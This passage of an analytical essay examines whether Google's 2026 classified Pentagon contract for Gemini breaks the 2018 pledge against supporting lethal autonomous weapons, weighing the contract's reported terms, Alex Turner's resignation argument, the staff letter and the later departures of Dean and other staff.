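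Stop Killer Robots left out the pledge, which is more surprising because the group campaigns against the weapons that the pledge covers. It accused Alphabet, Google's parent company, of having "reneged on its pledge", by which it meant the principles. It also recalled that Mary Wareham, then its coordinator, had written to the heads of Google and Alphabet in 2019 to recommend a public policy of never working on fully autonomous weapons. The weapons clause and DeepMind's signature were already in place, so Wareham evidently thought that neither committed Google as a whole to such a policy.

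Stuart Russell, who had signed the pledge, called Google's change "unfortunate" in SpaceWar's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025), an AFP interview. Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed FLI's 2015 letter while he worked at Google, said in April 2025 that he was "very disappointed", in an interview that Turner quotes. He guessed that the company feared ill-treatment by the Trump administration, but said he had no inside information.

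FLI and Toby Walsh seem to have made no public statement about the removal, perhaps because Google had changed its own document and not theirs. But nobody monitors the pledge, so the weeks after Google dropped its ban were an obvious time for the organisers to ask DeepMind whether it still stood by its signature. There is no sign that they did.

Google said little beyond the post. When Tiku and De Vynck asked specific questions about weapons and surveillance, a spokesperson declined to answer and referred them to the post. Computer Weekly asked whether Google intended to set any limits on how its AI is used and got no response. On 19 February, lawmakers asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to explain the company's new policies in writing (Senator Markey's office, *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*, 2025). Google does not appear to have commented on the pledge, and neither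 news report mentions a question about it.

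## Whether Google's 2026 Pentagon contract breaks the pledge

In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main family of AI models, built by DeepMind, for classified work. Google had removed the weapons clause almost fifteen months earlier. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, resigned over the contract and argued that the pledge's signatories at Google could not keep their word if they stayed. Whether he is right depends on what "support" means in the pledge and on Pentagon plans that are mostly secret.

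### What Google agreed to

Neither side has published the contract. Google confirmed it exists, but most of what outsiders know about its wording comes from The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarises that report. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". This rules out very little for autonomous weapons because, as Platformer pointed out, no federal statute addresses them.

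The contract does have a clause on autonomous weapons. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* gives the fullest version. Unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control", the clause says, Google's system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, including target selection.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this wording has no legal weight, so such a use would be unwelcome but would not breach the contract. According to The Decoder, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center at New York University said that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person stands between the choice of a target and the order to fire. So even a binding version of the clause might have allowed a weapon that the pledge forbids.

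Two other reported terms further weaken Google's position. The agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and Google must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Bullock reads the agreement to mean that Google would have to remove any technical safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). OpenAI claims to have kept full control of its safeguards in its February deal with the Pentagon, but Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other parts might undermine its assurances.

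Google will also have trouble finding out what the Pentagon does with Gemini. Classified networks are cut off from the public internet, and The Next Web reports that Google cannot see what users there ask the models or what they decide based on the answers.

### The staff letter and Google's defence

More than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military AI work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported the letter on 27 April. The Decoder reports that Google signed the contract the same day, while The Next Web gives the date as a day later. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, and about a third of signers asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan in early May that about a thousand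 people had signed, and that some colleagues still hadn't heard of the contract because Google had never clearly told them about it.

The staff argued that secrecy would keep Google's own representatives from knowing how the military used the technology, so the only safe course was to "reject any classified workloads". IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that they also warned of "irreparable damage" to Google's reputation. Their demand was much broader than the pledge, which lets signatories do classified work, such as translating intercepted messages or planning supplies, as long as the work does not support lethal autonomous weapons. The staff do not mention the pledge in the passages that The Decoder and The Next Web quote.

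A Google spokesperson called the contract an extension of a November agreement and said the company was still committed to the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". In Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), a spokesperson says Google is "proud" to be among the AI companies serving national security.

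Google could also point to its competitors. Nolan notes that several had accepted similar terms and that refusing carried legal and business risks. Anthropic, which insisted on contractual guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, lost its Pentagon business and was fighting in court against being labeled a "supply chain risk". These are understandable reasons for signing, but they don't affect whether the contract is compatible with the pledge, which has no exception for commercial pressure or competitors' actions.

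### Turner's argument

Turner spent the months before the signing trying to prevent it. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never gave him an answer. He left DeepMind on 9 June.

His argument starts from the promise that DeepMind, Hassabis, Legg and Dean made in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wants such weapons, he says, and Google has given up the power to keep Gemini out of them. He concludes that building the model Google supplies is a form of support, and that a signer who stays at the company to build it is breaking the promise.

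The promise is on record, but Turner goes too far when he says that Google's 2025 rewrite of its principles also appears to violate it, because changing a policy does not in itself help anyone make a weapon.

There is fairly good evidence that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons. Its 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to The Next Web, though that money could go to reconnaissance drones, missile defence, or drones whose operators approve every strike, none of which the pledge covers. Its quarrel with Anthropic is stronger evidence, because it chose to lose a supplier rather than accept a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. A customer with no interest in such weapons could have accepted the ban and given up little. The Pentagon may have been defending its principle that AI companies should permit every lawful use, but at the least it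 wanted to keep open the option of using these weapons.

The reported terms mostly support the claim that Google gave up its power to restrict how its models are used. The contract says the models should not be used in autonomous weapons, but if Bullock is right, Google could not enforce that provision. Google presumably can still decline to renew the contract, as it did with Project Maven after the 2018 protests, but it would have to learn that something had gone wrong before it had a reason to.

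This is also why Turner puts so much emphasis on Hassabis's claim that Google's principles had not changed when it removed the weapons clause. He pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, and many of his colleagues were disappointed. The disagreement has practical consequences under the contract, because Google can hardly weigh the benefits and risks of uses that it is not allowed to know about. Google's lawyers could have written the old weapons clause into a contract as a term, which they can't do with a promise to weigh each case.

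### Whether supplying Gemini is support

Turner's critics can say that failing to forbid a use is different from supporting it. He replies that ignorance is no excuse for a supplier that agreed not to be told how its product is used. That is fair in Google's case, because it accepted a contract that gives it no veto over uses on a network it cannot observe. But even without that excuse, somebody still has to show that there is a weapon, or a real prospect of one, for DeepMind to have supported.

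On the narrow reading of "support", the public evidence doesn't show a breach. Nobody has identified a lethal autonomous weapon that uses Gemini, or shown that DeepMind knew of one. On the wide reading, DeepMind broke its promise if Google supplied a useful model to a buyer that wanted such weapons. The evidence that the Pentagon wants them is strong enough to make a breach likely.

The narrow reading needed a correction for sellers who have good reason to expect their model to end up in such a weapon and set no real limits. It is hard to tell whether that correction applies to Google's contract. The clause mentions autonomous weapons and target selection, so both parties had these uses in mind. But the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that models like Gemini are too slow and too large to run on something like a drone. He was more worried about the precedent for later, more capable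 models.

However, a model can matter even if it isn't aboard the drone. According to The Decoder, Project Maven's software, which Palantir now sells, has helped select targets in the Iran conflict with support from Anthropic's Claude. If officers approved each of those targets, no lethal autonomous weapon was involved. But an army could drop the approval step without changing the model, and the model's maker would probably not find out if this happened on a classified network.

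On this corrected reading, the case for a breach is therefore good but not conclusive. It would be much stronger if the Pentagon asked Google to relax a filter that kept Gemini from choosing human targets without approval. Whoever made the change would have a specific reason to expect a forbidden use. If DeepMind's engineers made it, DeepMind could not claim ignorance even on the narrow reading.

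DeepMind is not reported to have signed the contract, and Google can sell Gemini whether or not DeepMind agrees, so DeepMind is less to blame for the terms. But it still helps supply the model, since it keeps building new versions knowing that Google has promised the Pentagon access.

### The drone-swarm competition

Google's best evidence that it still avoids weapons work is its withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon prize competition. Entrants were to develop technology that would turn commanders' spoken words, such as "left", into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. Google had advanced in the competition before it told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was pulling out. It cited a lack of "resourcing", but according to The Next Web, Bloomberg saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The withdrawal became public more than two months later,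 on the day Google confirmed the classified contract.

If the records are right, Google's review process can stop a project that the company's rewritten principles allow. Google may also have gone further than the pledge requires. A drone swarm that a commander steers by voice is a lethal autonomous weapon only if the drones choose and attack people without human approval, and it is unclear from the published description of the competition whether they would.

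But the withdrawal does little to answer Turner. The reviewers could reject the drone project because they knew what it was for. Under the classified contract, the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Google what it is using Gemini for, and another Pentagon supplier might use Gemini to help write the software for a similar swarm. Google has refused to build a particular military product but sells general-purpose tools that others could use to build it. That distinction matters a good deal under the narrow reading of the pledge, but hardly at all under the wide one.

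### Whether a signer should leave

Even if supplying Gemini counts as support, a signer might do more good by staying. Hassabis has offered a version of this defence. He told his biographer that he first wanted safety arrangements that did not depend on trust, but later focused on building trust so that he would have a seat "at the table" when a safety question came up.

Turner replies, "What steering?" He argues that the contract was perhaps the clearest ethical test Gemini would ever face, and that the people with a say in it got no binding restrictions. He concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse. He also guesses that Dean never threatened to leave, reasoning that a threat would have won some binding terms. That inference is weak, because the Pentagon was demanding the same freedom from every supplier and had just punished Anthropic for refusing, so even a threat from Dean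 could have failed.

Turner has a better answer, which does not depend on who tried what. The signers promised not to support these weapons, which is different from promising to do whatever would lead to the fewest of them. In his view, a pledge is meant to bind people "even when it is personally costly". A signer who stays because the consequences seem better may be deciding wisely, but still breaks the promise if the work counts as support.

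Some signers could keep the pledge without leaving Google, because it limits what people do, and they do very different things there. A signer who works on protein structures contributes little or nothing to what the Pentagon bought, and could keep the promise by staying on that work. Dean helped to lead Gemini, and Hassabis ran the laboratory that builds it. Someone in Dean's position could hardly have kept the job without contributing.

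Turner gives signers three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold to it, or quit. He adds that "wearing the pledge while saying nothing isn't one of them." This is the most persuasive part of his essay because it does not depend on reading "support" broadly. A signer who believes that supplying a general-purpose model is compatible with the pledge could say so in a paragraph. Openly giving up the pledge would also be honest, but it would not excuse anything the signer had done while still bound by it.

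### What the signatories did

Of the signatories at Google, Dean did the most in public. Early in 2026 he posted against using AI for lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In March he signed an amicus brief, a court filing by outsiders, supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Turner, who had asked him to sign it, credits him with departing from the company's position. Over lunch that month, Turner hoped Dean would go further and threaten to resign if Google made its own deal.

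Dean stayed for more than three months after Google signed. On 5 August, Google announced that he was leaving after 27 years. Fortune (2026) reported that he was co-founding Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Pichai told staff in a message, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Google is a founding investor and will provide cloud computing. In a farewell post quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*, Dean called it "an absolute pleasure" to have worked with his colleagues.

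Nothing in this suggests that Dean resigned in protest. Turner later added a note to his essay praising Dean for honouring the pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information connected the departure with the contract. Dean did stop contributing to Gemini, as Turner's argument required. But if that argument is right, he had already been breaking the pledge since April, and leaving to start a Google-funded company is poor evidence that he meant to keep it.

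On the same day, Hassabis handed the daily running of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, and became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. A Google spokesperson said his move was unrelated to Dean's, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Hassabis is now less directly involved in building Gemini, but he told staff he would keep advising its leaders. He mentioned neither the Pentagon nor the pledge in his message.

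Legg has also stayed at DeepMind. Neither he nor Hassabis seems to have commented publicly on the pledge since Google signed the contract, and Dean's known statements against autonomous weapons came before it. So none of the three has publicly explained his position or renounced the pledge, either of which would have let a signer stay.

The pledge also binds prominent signatories at other companies, including Musk. Nolan reports that Musk's xAI agreed before Google did to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems for all lawful purposes. Musk signed the pledge only for himself, but he leads the company and could have refused the deal, so Turner's argument applies to him at least as strongly as to Dean. The Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies on 1 May, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). 王 (2026),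 in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of a BBC report, names Microsoft and Musk's SpaceX among them.

Suleyman's case is harder to judge. Microsoft has accepted terms similar to Google's, according to Nolan, but Suleyman does not run the company. If the Pentagon gets models that his group built, he is in much the same position as Hassabis. If it gets only other companies' models through Microsoft's cloud, his work may contribute nothing. The published accounts of the agreement do not show which models the Pentagon gets, or whether Microsoft and xAI also agreed to adjust their safety filters on request.

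### The resignations

René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also left, resigning in June. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026), whose title repeats his verdict on the company, reports that his decision had become "unavoidable". In his farewell letter he referred to Google's 2018 AI principles. Business Insider describes these as including "a pledge" not to develop weapons, but they are Google's own document, separate from the pledge DeepMind signed. Mayrhofer did not work at DeepMind, so its signature had never committed him or his part of the company to anything.

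Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, left on 20 October. She had joined in 2023 and worked on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday. She also objected to Google's work for the Israeli military. In her resignation letter she wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would have "a net positive impact on society", which is a much broader objection than one to autonomous weapons. She told the BBC that she had lost faith in the company's "stated ethical values", which the BBC took to mean Google's AI Principles. Neither she nor Mayrhofer is known to have cited the pledge as a reason for leaving.

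Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, had resigned earlier that month. He objected to weak governance and said that Google seemed to have "limited visibility" into how the Pentagon was using its AI. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which quotes the BBC's report at length, includes a Google spokesperson's reply that the company has a consistent process for reviewing such contracts and forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns.

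Liguori said that her contract in principle forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. If other employees' contracts have the same term, that is also a problem for the pledge, because outsiders rely largely on employees to learn of a breach.
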